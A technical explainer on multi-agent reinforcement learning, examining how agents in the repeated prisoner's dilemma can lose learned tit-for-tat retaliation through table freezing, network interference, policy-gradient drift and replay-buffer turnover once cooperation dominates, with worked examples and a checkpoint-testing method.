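# How reinforcement learning agents can lose learned retaliation once cooperation dominates their experience

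## Learned retaliation and what cooperation does to an agent's experience

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers often use simple repeated games to study whether such agents come to cooperate. In some of these games, agents learn to retaliate, which means they lower a partner's payoff after that partner defects, or fails to cooperate.

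Retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish partner. When this leads everyone to cooperate, the agents almost never encounter defection, but they keep learning from the interactions they do have. Whether the retaliatory response survives this further training depends on the learning rule, the data the agent stores, and what the few remaining defections are like.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

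In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) has its agents play a version in which both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Equivalently, each player starts with 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting in any single round, whatever the partner does, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had cooperated.

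An agent that sees only its partner's last move can be in two states and can cooperate or defect in each, so it has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) and reverse tit-for-tat (do the opposite of the partner's last move). In the after-defection state, where the partner has just defected, a tit-for-tat agent and an always-defect agent both defect. Only the tit-for-tat agent is responding to its partner, since the other would have defected anyway.

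Tit-for-tat protects cooperation because it makes the partner's problem very simple. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, a player facing tit-for-tat only has to keep track of its own last move, because the opponent will play that move next. With the payoffs above, a player who defects once gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, when it cooperates again and gets 0 instead of 3. Defection is therefore worthwhile only for a player who values the next round less than a third as much as the present one.

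An agent can also retaliate only some of the time. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) describe an agent by p, the probability that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q, the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat is p = 1, q = 0, and the probability of retaliation is 1 − q. Their analysis shows that a patient partner gains from cooperating more only if p − q exceeds the ratio of the cost of cooperation to its benefit, which is 1/3 in this game. An agent that always rewards cooperation must therefore punish more than a third of defections to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Its probability of retaliation could fall from 1 to 1/2 without making defection profitable, but at 1/4 a selfish learner would do better by defecting.

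### How the agents learn

The state is the information an agent uses to choose an action, here its partner's last move. The designer decides what the state includes, and *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes how strongly this decision affects whether agents cooperate. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2026) gives the standard formal definitions.

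Q-learning estimates the action values from experience. After each move the agent corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the partner always defects, and the agent currently rates both moves in the after-defection state at 10. If the agent defects, it earns 1 and returns to the same state, so the new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the estimate stays at 10. If it cooperates, it earns 0, the new evidence is 9, and the estimate for cooperating falls to 9.9. From then on the agent prefers to meet defection with defection, and this retaliation consists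 only of the estimate for defecting being higher than the estimate for cooperating.

The agent usually takes the action it rates best, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random. Without these random picks, it might never discover that an action it rarely tries is better. Anastassacos and colleagues fixed ε at 0.05 for moves in the game. Half of the random picks match the preferred move, so an agent that wants to cooperate defects by accident in 2.5% of rounds.

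Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly to raise expected reward, without ranking the actions by value. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents learn this way, making small changes to p and q. The changes to q shrink as the partner defects less often.

An agent with two states and two actions can keep its four values in a lookup table. Larger problems need a neural network, which computes the values from shared parameters. Bagus and Gepperth (2022) state in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning* that an update to a table changes only the entry for the last state and action, whereas an update to a network modifies all its trainable parameters. Training a network can therefore change the value of an unused response, which a table would leave unchanged.

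Many Q-learners also train on stored experience. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) defines a replay buffer as a store of the agent's most recent M transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent draws training batches from this buffer, so it can keep learning from a defection until newer transitions replace it. Policy-gradient learners usually keep experience for a much shorter time. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes them as using short trajectories immediately and then discarding them. Anastassacos and colleagues trained Q-learners but refreshed their buffers after every episode, to keep the data relevant as each agent's partners also changed their behavior.

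Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier learned behaviour, and its cause is interference: training on one situation changes the network's output for another. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, trained one network on three navigation tasks in turn, and performance on each task dropped as soon as training moved to the next. The same network learned all three about as well as separate networks did when the tasks came mixed together, so it had room for them all. (Rolnick and colleagues use the word "interference" more narrowly, for the effect of tasks on one another when a network trains on them together.)

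### How defection drops out of the data

Anastassacos and colleagues trained agents that chose partners based on each candidate's last move and then played the dilemma. Agents paired at random learned only to defect. With partner choice, defection dominated for roughly the first 2,500 episodes, after which the agents learned to pick recent cooperators and exploit them. Exploitation fell steeply from about episode 5,000, as agents began to defect against exploiters. Mutual cooperation climbed from about 7,500, became the most common outcome around 10,000 and had mostly stabilised by 15,000, when the majority of agents played something close to tit-for-tat. The agents still retaliated at that point, but it is an open question what happens to retaliation if training continues for a long time while cooperation dominates.

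An agent's visitation distribution is the share of its experience that falls in each state. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, measure it by counting the rounds spent in each state and dividing by the total number of rounds. The distribution shifts when partners change their behaviour, even if the rules of the game stay the same.

Retaliation does not always make defections rare. Random exploration can flip a move in either direction, so an agent that means to defect sometimes cooperates by accident. If two tit-for-tat agents make both kinds of slip at the same constant rate, Wolfe and Plotkin's formula for long-run cooperation implies that each spends half of all rounds in the after-defection state. One accidental defection sets off a chain of answering defections, and only an accidental cooperation can end it. Two agents who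 always intend to cooperate spend 2.5% of rounds in that state if their accident rate is 2.5%. At the same accident rate, two agents who return cooperation but forgive half of all defections spend about 5% of rounds there.

Agents stop experiencing the state that follows a defection only if something ends the echo. Forgiveness can end it, and so can partner choice. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the partners that Anastassacos and colleagues' agents selected had cooperated in their previous interaction. Declining exploration ends the echo most completely, because two tit-for-tat agents that are both cooperating when random moves stop will never see another defection. Meylahn and Schäfer note that many studies of pricing algorithms let exploration decline over time.

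### Why a falling count of punishments is ambiguous

The number of times an agent punishes can fall even if its response to defection stays the same, because the count also depends on how many rounds follow a defection. Early in training, 400 rounds in 1,000 might follow a defection, and an agent that retaliates 95% of the time would punish 380 times. If only 25 rounds in 1,000 follow a defection later, the same agent would punish about 24 times, or 94% less often. If exploration has stopped and the partner never defects, the count is zero for both a perfect retaliator and an unconditional cooperator.

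*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) builds a safeguard against a related misreading into its learning method. Its agents punish less when past punishment has failed to reduce defection, unless defection is already very rare, since punishment may be what keeps it rare.

Economists who study people in repeated games have long had the same problem. Romero and Rosokha (2023) observe that the record contains choices and not strategies, so they elicited strategies from their subjects directly. In the experiments reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people who had to explain a history that fitted several strategies equally well tended to infer a punishing one. This tendency could easily lead someone watching two peaceful agents to believe they would retaliate when they would not.

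An agent's record may show no retaliation for several reasons. The agent may never have learned to retaliate. In disuse, the agent has kept a learned response that still suits its partners but has had no occasion to use it. In freezing, the response stays unchanged because training doesn't update it, even if the partners have changed and it no longer suits them. A frozen response may still be the right one, but only by chance, because training isn't correcting it.

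Erosion is the loss, during further training, of a retaliatory response that an agent had demonstrably learned. Sometimes the agent loses the response because new experience correctly shows that retaliation no longer benefits it. This is unlearning, and it is not necessarily a fault. Among the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues, for instance, when one punished a defector by defecting, others could see that defection in the next round and became less likely to choose that agent as a partner. Erosion through interference has no such justification, because the response changes as a side effect of training on cooperative rounds.

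### The checkpoint test

Telling these histories apart requires an intervention. The researcher saves copies of the agent, called checkpoints, throughout training, including the period when defection is still common. Each copy then plays, with learning switched off, against a scripted partner that cooperates for a while and defects at a chosen round. The researcher records the probability that the copy defects in reply, minus the probability that it defects in a matched game without the scripted defection. Without that subtraction, an agent that always defects would appear to retaliate every time.

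| History | Retaliation while defection was common | Retaliation after long cooperation | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Low | Low | None |
| Disuse | High | High | Retaliation still pays against present partners |
| Freezing | High | High and unchanged | No update touched the response, whether or not it still pays |
| Unlearning | High | Low | Training included defections after which retaliation did not pay |
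| Erosion through interference | High | Low | The drop came from training on other states |

The last column takes extra work to fill in. To test whether retaliation still earns a higher return than cooperation, the researcher can start games in the after-defection state against the current partners, force retaliation in half of them and cooperation in the other half, and compare the returns. This comparison leaves out one benefit of retaliation, which is that it may teach a learning partner not to defect again even if it earns less against a fixed partner. The researcher can also check the training log. If no after-defection transition entered any batch between two checkpoints, unlearning cannot explain a drop in retaliation between them.

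Parts of this test are already routine. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing agents, runs matches against scripted opponents at the start and after every tenth of training, though it measures points and wins rather than retaliation. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) evaluates fixed policies for clustering and welfare after 50 to 800 training episodes of a social dilemma. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) tests trained agents against a scripted opponent that always defects in a coin-collecting game. Against this opponent, an unconditional cooperator earns about −0.31, while agents from a rival training method earned −0.03, which suggests that they retaliated. These returns depend on both retaliation and general skill at the game, so the probability of the retaliatory move itself is the better measure.

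The closest model for testing whether an agent has lost retaliation comes from single-agent work. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) took an agent that could already handle the later rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and trained it on the whole game from the first room. They tested it in one of those later rooms throughout training, although it did not reach that room again in ordinary play until about 20 million steps in. A test of retaliation would similarly place the agent in the state that follows a defection, which its own behaviour no longer reaches.

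Learning has to be off during the test, or the agent may change while the researcher is measuring it. *Trial without Error* (2017) gives a further reason for saving many checkpoints. It describes an agent trained to avoid a penalised move in the game Pong. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability of that move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3, so a single late checkpoint could have captured either extreme.

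One scripted defection is enough to show how an agent that sees only the last move responds to defection, but agents with longer memories need more varied tests. Some might ignore a first defection and punish the second, or respond differently to a defection after long cooperation than to one during a series of defections. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent retaliated when its opponent defected in round 6, then returned to cooperation when the opponent made a conciliatory move in round 7. Running this simple two-step sequence on such agents at every checkpoint would show whether they still retaliate and whether they still stop when the opponent is conciliatory.

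## Why a lookup table keeps an unused response and a neural network may lose it

Once two retaliating agents have settled into cooperation and stopped making random moves, neither returns to the state that follows a defection. Further training may still change their response to defection, depending on whether they store their values in a table or compute them with a neural network.

### Freezing in a table

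Suppose an agent's table values cooperating at 20 and defecting at 14 after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, the values are 12 for cooperating and 15 for defecting, so the agent retaliates. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate α be 0.1. A round of mutual cooperation gives a reward of 3 and leads back to the same state, so the update target is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the entry at 20 moves to 20.1. With more of these rounds it rises towards 30, the discounted value of receiving 3 in every future round. The other three entries don't change, however many of these rounds the agents play.

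*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) shows that the expected updates bring a table to the correct values if every state-action pair keeps some share of the training data and the learning rate is small enough. If a pair's share is zero, its value does not change.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, count it as a strength of tables that a tabular agent never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes. This is reassuring if the environment stays the same, but in a repeated game the environment includes the partner, who may also be learning. The value of 15 might date from a time when punished partners went back to cooperating. The table keeps it at 15 even if the present partner would respond to punishment by defecting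 forever. This freezing matters in practice because many simulations of algorithmic pricing use tabular agents.

A frozen entry has no effect on the rest of the table until a partner defects. Q-learning then uses the old value to estimate what the new state is worth. The cooperator has earned 0 and moved to a state whose best entry is 15, so the update target for cooperating is 0 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, even if the 15 is out of date.

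An agent's behaviour can also change while its values stay fixed. Some agents pick each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature). *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) derives this rule as the best policy for an agent rewarded for acting unpredictably. If the after-defection values are 12 for cooperating and 15 for retaliating, such an agent retaliates 73% of the time at a temperature of 3 and 95% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature during training therefore makes retaliation more frequent even if the after-defection entries haven't been updated. Researchers comparing checkpoints should test them all at the same temperature.

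### How an update in one state reaches another

A network's values all depend on one set of weights, θ. After the agent takes action a in state s, the learner changes every weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the value it is correcting:

θ ← θ + α δ ∇Q(s, a)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule, which equals the new evidence minus the old estimate. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) gives, for each weight, the change in Q(s, a) per unit change in that weight.

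Now let u be a state that the agent did not visit, and b an action there. To find the change in Q(u, b), multiply the change in each weight by that weight's influence on Q(u, b) and add up the results:

change in Q(u, b) ≈ α δ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(u, b)

Achiam and colleagues derive this formula from a first-order Taylor expansion, so the terms it omits grow with the square of the change in the weights. The formula is exact if each value is a weighted sum of fixed features.

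The learning rate α scales every change equally. The error δ affects the size of each change and, together with the overlap, determines its direction. If the agent already predicts its cooperative rounds perfectly, δ is zero and the update changes nothing. Drift can therefore occur only if the agent's predictions about cooperation still contain errors after defections have stopped.

The last factor, the dot product of the two gradients, is usually called the neural tangent kernel and measures the overlap between the two values. It is large and positive when the weights that strongly raise one value also strongly raise the other, and negative when raising one value lowers the other. In a table, no weight affects two entries, so the overlap is zero and under the formula the unused response's value stays frozen.

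In practice the learner averages over batches from a replay buffer, and each pair of state and action contributes in proportion to its share of the buffer. Achiam and colleagues write the averaged update as

Q ← Q + α K D (target − Q)

where K is the matrix of all the overlaps and D holds the shares. A pair that has dropped out of the buffer has a share of zero. Its value still moves, because errors elsewhere reach it through K, but its own error drops out of the sum however large it becomes. The after-defection values can therefore drift a long way without meeting any correction.

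### Losing retaliation in 36 updates

The smallest agent that shows the effect describes its situation with two numbers, called features. They are (1, 0) after the partner cooperated and (1, 1) after the partner defected. Each action has its own pair of weights, and the value of the action is the sum of features times weights. Let the weights be (20, −8) for cooperating and (14, 1) for defecting. These weights give the same four values as the table above:

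| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperation | 20 | 14 |
| After defection | 20 − 8 = 12 | 14 + 1 = 15 |

The agent retaliates, since 15 exceeds 12. It now trains only on mutual cooperation. The second feature is 0 in every one of those rounds, so only the first cooperate weight, w, changes. The new evidence is 3 + 0.9w, the error is 3 − 0.1w, and each update adds 0.1 × (3 − 0.1w). The first update takes w from 20 to 20.1. After n updates

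w = 30 − 10 × 0.99ⁿ

The value of cooperating after a defection is w − 8, so it rises with w, while the value of retaliating stays at 15. At the 36th update w rises from 22.97 to 23.04, and once it is above 23 the agent would answer a defection by cooperating, even though it has not visited the after-defection state since training on mutual cooperation began. If training continues, the value of cooperating in that state approaches 22, and the agent's preference for cooperating there becomes more than twice as large as its earlier preference for retaliating.

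The same 36 rounds in the table leave the response to defection exactly as it was.

The agent stopped retaliating because its estimate for the alternative rose as cooperation went well, while its estimate for retaliation stayed the same. A starting value of 20 corresponds to a payoff of 2 per round, which is plausible for a population where some partners still defect. As partners become reliable, the value of cooperating climbs towards 30, and the shared weight carries the increase into a state where the agent has not tested whether it applies. This interference would erode retaliation in the same way even if the agent's next partner were going to exploit every unpunished defection.

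A lower learning rate slows the loss, which takes 357 updates at α = 0.01. Whether retaliation is lost at all depends on how much the cooperative value has left to rise. If w had already reached 30 while defections were still common, and the agent had also fitted the after-defection values to 12 and 15, the error would be zero and retaliation would survive indefinitely. Retaliation survives in this agent if its margin (3 here) is larger than the remaining rise (10 here) multiplied by an overlap fraction. This fraction is the overlap between the two states divided by the trained state's overlap with itself, and it equals 1 in the example. If it were one half, the loss would take 92 updates at the original learning rate. If it were one quarter, the value of cooperating after a defection would never rise by more than 2.5, which is less than the margin, so the agent would keep retaliating.

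### How large the overlap is in real networks

Theory gives the overlap for very wide networks. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) prove that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, the overlaps stay constant during reinforcement learning, even as batches and targets change. For ReLU networks, a common type, they also give a formula for calculating the overlap from the angle between two inputs. Their network takes the state and action together as one input.

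The formula still gives substantial overlaps for a network with one hidden layer when each state and each action has its own on/off switch in the input, an arrangement meant to imitate a table. A rise of 1 in the value of cooperating after cooperation raises the value of cooperating after a defection by 0.47, because the two inputs share the "cooperate" switch. It also raises the value of retaliating by 0.16, even though those inputs have no active switch in common. The margin therefore shrinks by about 0.31. With the starting values from the worked example, the full rise of 10 shrinks the margin by 3.12, slightly more than its starting value of 3. Retaliation would disappear after 325 updates instead of 36, but it would survive if the margin started at 3.2.

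Networks of ordinary size may interfere less than this. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update at one moment changed the error at moments up to 30 steps on either side. When the networks learned by regression on an expert agent's values, updates also reduced the error at nearby moments. Under Q-learning, this effect was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. The likely reason is bootstrapping, or correcting one estimate towards another that is itself changing. When they made the learner rely less on its own estimates and more on the rewards that followed, the gradients at neighbouring moments became more alike.

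This evidence suggests that a deep Q-learner can behave more like a table than the theory of wide networks implies. If so, retaliation would erode more slowly and sometimes only partly. The evidence also suggests that agents trained on long sequences of actual rewards are more prone to this erosion. But two moments of an Atari game can differ in thousands of pixels, whereas the two states in the repeated dilemma may differ in a single input, so I would not assume that low overlap between Atari states means low overlap between the dilemma's states.

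The overlap also lets a network respond sensibly to situations that were not in its training, so *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* treats generalisation and interference as one phenomenon.

 That work (2022) describes the right amount of interference as an open problem.

Designers can try to reduce the overlap. Tang and Berseth (2024) measured how much networks change outside the training batch and, in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, add a penalty for such changes. The learner draws a second batch from the replay buffer, and its loss increases if its outputs on that batch differ from those before the previous update. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes the penalty as shrinking the off-diagonal entries of K, which are the overlaps between different inputs. But once after-defection transitions have left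 the buffer, the second batch contains none of them, so the penalty protects retaliation only if it also happens to reduce the overlap with states absent from the buffer.

### When interference strengthens retaliation

Retaliation depends on a margin, which is how much more the agent values defecting than cooperating after a defection. An update at a cooperative state changes this margin by αδ times a difference in overlap, where α is the learning rate and δ is the error. The difference is the trained value's overlap with the value of defecting after a defection, minus its overlap with the value of cooperating after a defection. Retaliation gets stronger whenever δ and this difference have the same sign.

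The worked example has a positive error and a negative difference, so the margin shrinks. If the error were negative instead, the margin would grow. For example, if the first cooperate weight starts at 35 instead of 20, and the second at −23 so that cooperating after a defection is still worth 12, training lowers the first weight towards 30. The value of cooperating after a defection then falls from 12 towards 7, so the margin grows from 3 towards 8. This starting point is realistic because, as St-Arnaud and colleagues note, deep Q-networks tend to overestimate values.

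The effect on retaliation also depends on which action the agent takes. Suppose the original agent once defects at random against a cooperating partner. It earns 4 and sees that its partner has just cooperated, so the new evidence is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, against an old estimate of 14. The update raises the first defect weight by 0.8, which also raises the value of retaliating from 15 to 15.8, so exploiting a cooperator has made the agent more retaliatory.

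How the designer codes the two states can alone determine whether the agent loses its learned retaliation. In each row below, the agent starts with the same four values and trains only on mutual cooperation until the value of cooperating after cooperation approaches 30.

| Features after cooperation | Features after defection | Overlap relative to the trained state's own | Value of cooperating after defection | Retaliation (worth 15) |
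|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1), equivalent to a table | 0 | Stays at 12 | Kept |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | Rises towards 22 | Lost |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | Stays at 12 | Kept |
| (½, 1) | (½, −1) | −0.6 | Falls towards 6 | Strengthened |

All four codings carry the same information and can represent the same values, so finding erosion in one network, or not finding it, is evidence about that network's representation as well as about the game.

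Bengio and colleagues call interference constructive when an update that reduces one error also reduces another. Such interference could still end retaliation if partners have become more forgiving since the agent last met a defection, because the update could make the agent's estimate of the value of cooperating after a defection both more accurate and high enough that it stops retaliating.

### Policy gradients at unvisited states

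The simplest policy-gradient learner keeps a separate score for each action in each state, and a softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient of expected reward with respect to each score:

d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the policy's average in that state.

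If the partner never defects, d is zero for the after-defection state and its scores stop changing, as in a Q-table. If the state's share falls from 40% to 2.5%, learning there becomes sixteen times slower, other things being equal. Learning also slows as the agent becomes more certain which action to take. With two actions, the product of the last two factors is π(1 − π) times the difference in value between the actions. The term π(1 − π) is 0.25 for an agent that retaliates half the time and about 0.01 for one that retaliates 99% of the time. An agent that almost always retaliates is therefore slow to unlearn the response even when defections occur, and one that has almost stopped retaliating is slow to relearn it.

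A variant called the natural policy gradient rescales each step so that, in its exact form, the visitation share cancels and the agent learns as fast in rarely visited states as in common ones. This helps when defections are rare. But the result covers only states that the agent can reach, and it can't reach the after-defection state if its partner never defects. A practical learner must also estimate the advantages from samples, and it gets no samples from a state it never enters.

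With shared weights, the freeze breaks down for policies just as it does for values. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analyse a policy small enough to work through by hand. It faces two situations with two possible actions, and a different action is right in each. Tit-for-tat has this structure, and in its terms the policy is

P(cooperate after cooperation) = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)
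P(defect after defection) = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ each serve one situation, and θ₃ is a general bias towards cooperating. Schaul and colleagues calculate that the gradients for the two situations have a cosine similarity of −1/2 whatever the weights are, so that progress in one always pulls against the other. Without the shared bias the similarity is zero.

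When this policy is trained only on rounds that follow cooperation, every step raises θ₁ and θ₃ equally, so the log-odds of cooperating after cooperation rise twice as fast as the log-odds of retaliating fall. If both probabilities start at 90%, the probability of retaliating falls to 73% by the time the probability of cooperating after cooperation reaches 99%, and to 46% by the time it reaches 99.9%.

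The second of these stages takes almost ten times as long as the first, since the gradient shrinks as the policy becomes certain. In the worked example with values, w stops at 30, but here the drift never stops. The best response to a cooperating partner is to cooperate with certainty, which a softmax policy only approaches as its scores grow without limit, so the shared bias keeps rising, ever more slowly. When both situations stay in the training data, the only stable end point of the system that Schaul and colleagues study is the right action in both. But a cooperating pair no longer produces the after-defection data needed for recovery.

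Tang and Berseth also apply the overlap formula to large policy networks and point out a consequence for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO limits how far an action's probability can usefully move from its earlier value during a round of updates, but only for the states in the current batch. The policy can stay within the limit in every cooperative round it trains on and still move beyond it in the after-defection state, and the quantities that PPO computes would not show this.

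### Weight decay, entropy bonuses and reference policies

Many learners add terms unrelated to the game's payoffs to their objective. The effect of these terms on an unused response depends on whether they act directly on the weights or only on the states the agent visits.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. In a Q-table it shrinks the values 12 and 15 by the same proportion, so an agent that picks the higher value still retaliates. In a softmax table it shrinks the scores, and the probability of retaliating drifts towards 50%. With shared features it can do more damage, because cooperative rounds keep restoring some weights and not others. If cooperative rounds hold the first cooperate weight at 20 for the earlier agent with weights (20, −8) and (14, 1), while the other three weights decay, retaliation ends once those three have lost about 13% of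 their size. This happens even if the agent predicts its cooperative payoffs perfectly, in which case interference alone would change nothing.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. A reference-policy penalty penalizes it for departing from an earlier or standard policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Hussing and colleagues define both terms as averages over the states that the current policy visits. In a state it never visits, the bonus does not push the probability of retaliation towards 50%, and the penalty does not keep it close to the reference policy's. A reference policy that retaliates perfectly therefore gives no direct protection to an agent whose partners never defect. To get that protection, the designer would have to evaluate the penalty on deliberately chosen states that follow a defection.

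*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* studies a log-barrier penalty that weights all states equally and grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. In the after-defection state of a cooperating pair, the payoff part of the gradient is zero, so only the penalty changes the policy, and it moves the probability of retaliating towards 50%. Retaliation would be weaker but might still be useful, because under Wolfe and Plotkin's condition punishing half of all defections can be enough.

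Terms that act only on visited states can still affect retaliation through shared weights. In the tit-for-tat policy with a shared bias, retaliation falls only while the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation. An entropy bonus opposes that increase. If the bonus balances the payoffs' push toward cooperation when the agent cooperates after cooperation 99% of the time, the shared bias stops rising and retaliation stays at 73%.

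## How cooperation empties the replay buffer and changes what a defection means

A deep Q-learner's value estimates for what follows a defection are corrected as long as its replay buffer still holds transitions from those situations. Once the agent learns to cooperate successfully, it stops generating new ones, and when the last of the old ones leaves the buffer, the estimates drift uncorrected. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes the same process in robot learning. As a policy improves, it fills the buffer with thousands of nearly identical routine transitions, and the learner samples the rare ones less and less often until newer data overwrites them.

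### A buffer of one million transitions

A common arrangement keeps the last million transitions and draws a random batch of 32 after every four steps, so the learner uses each transition about eight times before discarding it. This is the baseline in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015).

Suppose that 30% of the buffer consists of after-defection transitions, spread evenly, when all partners start to cooperate for good. Each new step adds a cooperative transition and pushes out the oldest one, which has a 30% chance of being an after-defection transition. After k steps their share is

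0.3 × (1 − k / 1,000,000)

After-defection transitions therefore make up 15% of the buffer after 500,000 steps and none of it after a million. An average batch of 32 contains 9.6 of them at the start and 4.8 at the halfway point. Over the whole million steps, the agent makes 250,000 updates and draws after-defection transitions about 1.2 million times. The linear agent that lost retaliation in 36 updates was training on mutual cooperation alone, which an agent with this buffer doesn't do until the last old defection has gone. A checkpoint test 500,000 steps into cooperation would therefore be weak evidence of how well retaliation survives without after-defection data.

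A partner that still explores keeps defecting occasionally. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, note that a buffer of N transitions contains εN random actions on average if the agent explores at rate ε. Half of a cooperator's random moves are defections, so a partner with ε = 0.0002 defects by accident about once in 10,000 steps. If the players return to cooperation at once, each accident gives the agent one transition that follows a defection, and a full buffer of one million transitions holds about 100 of them. With batches of 32, about one batch in 312 then contains such a transition. At ε = 0.05, the rate that Anastassacos and colleagues used, the buffer would hold about 25,000, and more than half of all batches would contain at least one.

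Even 100 transitions in a million can eventually correct an estimate. Suppose the linear agent trains on one transition at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and one draw in 10,000 contains the result of cooperating after a defection. Each such draw makes a lasting correction of about a tenth of the error in that estimate, so halving the error takes seven draws, or about 70,000 updates. Interference ended retaliation in 36 updates. The estimate can therefore stay wrong for a long time before the rare data corrects it. The corrected value will fit accidental defections, regardless of what the agent learned from the earlier, deliberate ones.

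### Smaller, mixed and prioritised buffers

A buffer of 10,000 transitions loses its old defections a hundred times sooner. With one accident per 10,000 steps it holds one after-defection transition on average, and none at all about 37% of the time. On the other hand, the agent learns from each accident sooner. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, calculate that if the learner draws one transition per step from a buffer of size m, the chance of drawing a given new one within k steps is

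1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

If the agent replays one randomly chosen transition per step, the chance that it replays a given transition within 1,000 steps is 9.5% for a buffer of 10,000 and 0.1% for a buffer of a million. Zhang and Sutton propose adding the newest transition to every batch, so that each transition affects training at least once, as soon as it occurs. In their grid world, a neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100 and learned fast with 10,000, but failed to find the best route with 100,000 or more. A designer who chooses the buffer size that gives the fastest learning may well choose one that soon discards the defections.

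If the buffer is refreshed after every episode, as in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments, one episode without defections leaves the agent with no data on what follows a defection. The constant exploration rate in those experiments compensated for this by producing new accidental defections.

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of the agent's whole history. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) uses a version that assigns each transition a random number on arrival and stores those with the highest numbers. Every transition has the same chance of being in the store, however old it is. The share of transitions that follow a defection falls as the history grows, but it never reaches zero.

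| Steps since cooperation began | Latest 1,000,000 transitions | Latest 10,000 transitions | Reservoir of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500,000 | 15% | 0 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| 9,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 3% |

The table assumes a million steps of training before cooperation began and leaves out accidental defections, which would add at most about 0.01 percentage points.

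Isele and Cosgun compared four rules for choosing which transitions to store while a network learned to drive through five kinds of intersection in turn. Reservoir sampling and a rule that spread the stored transitions evenly over the states both prevented catastrophic forgetting, but storing the most surprising or the most rewarding transitions did not. A rule based on surprise keeps whatever the network predicts badly, so it would tend to drop the record of a defection once the agent had learned to predict what follows. The even-spread rule did better than the reservoir when the network trained for 2,000 steps on one task and then 25,000 on another, which is the case closest to a short period of defection followed by long cooperation.

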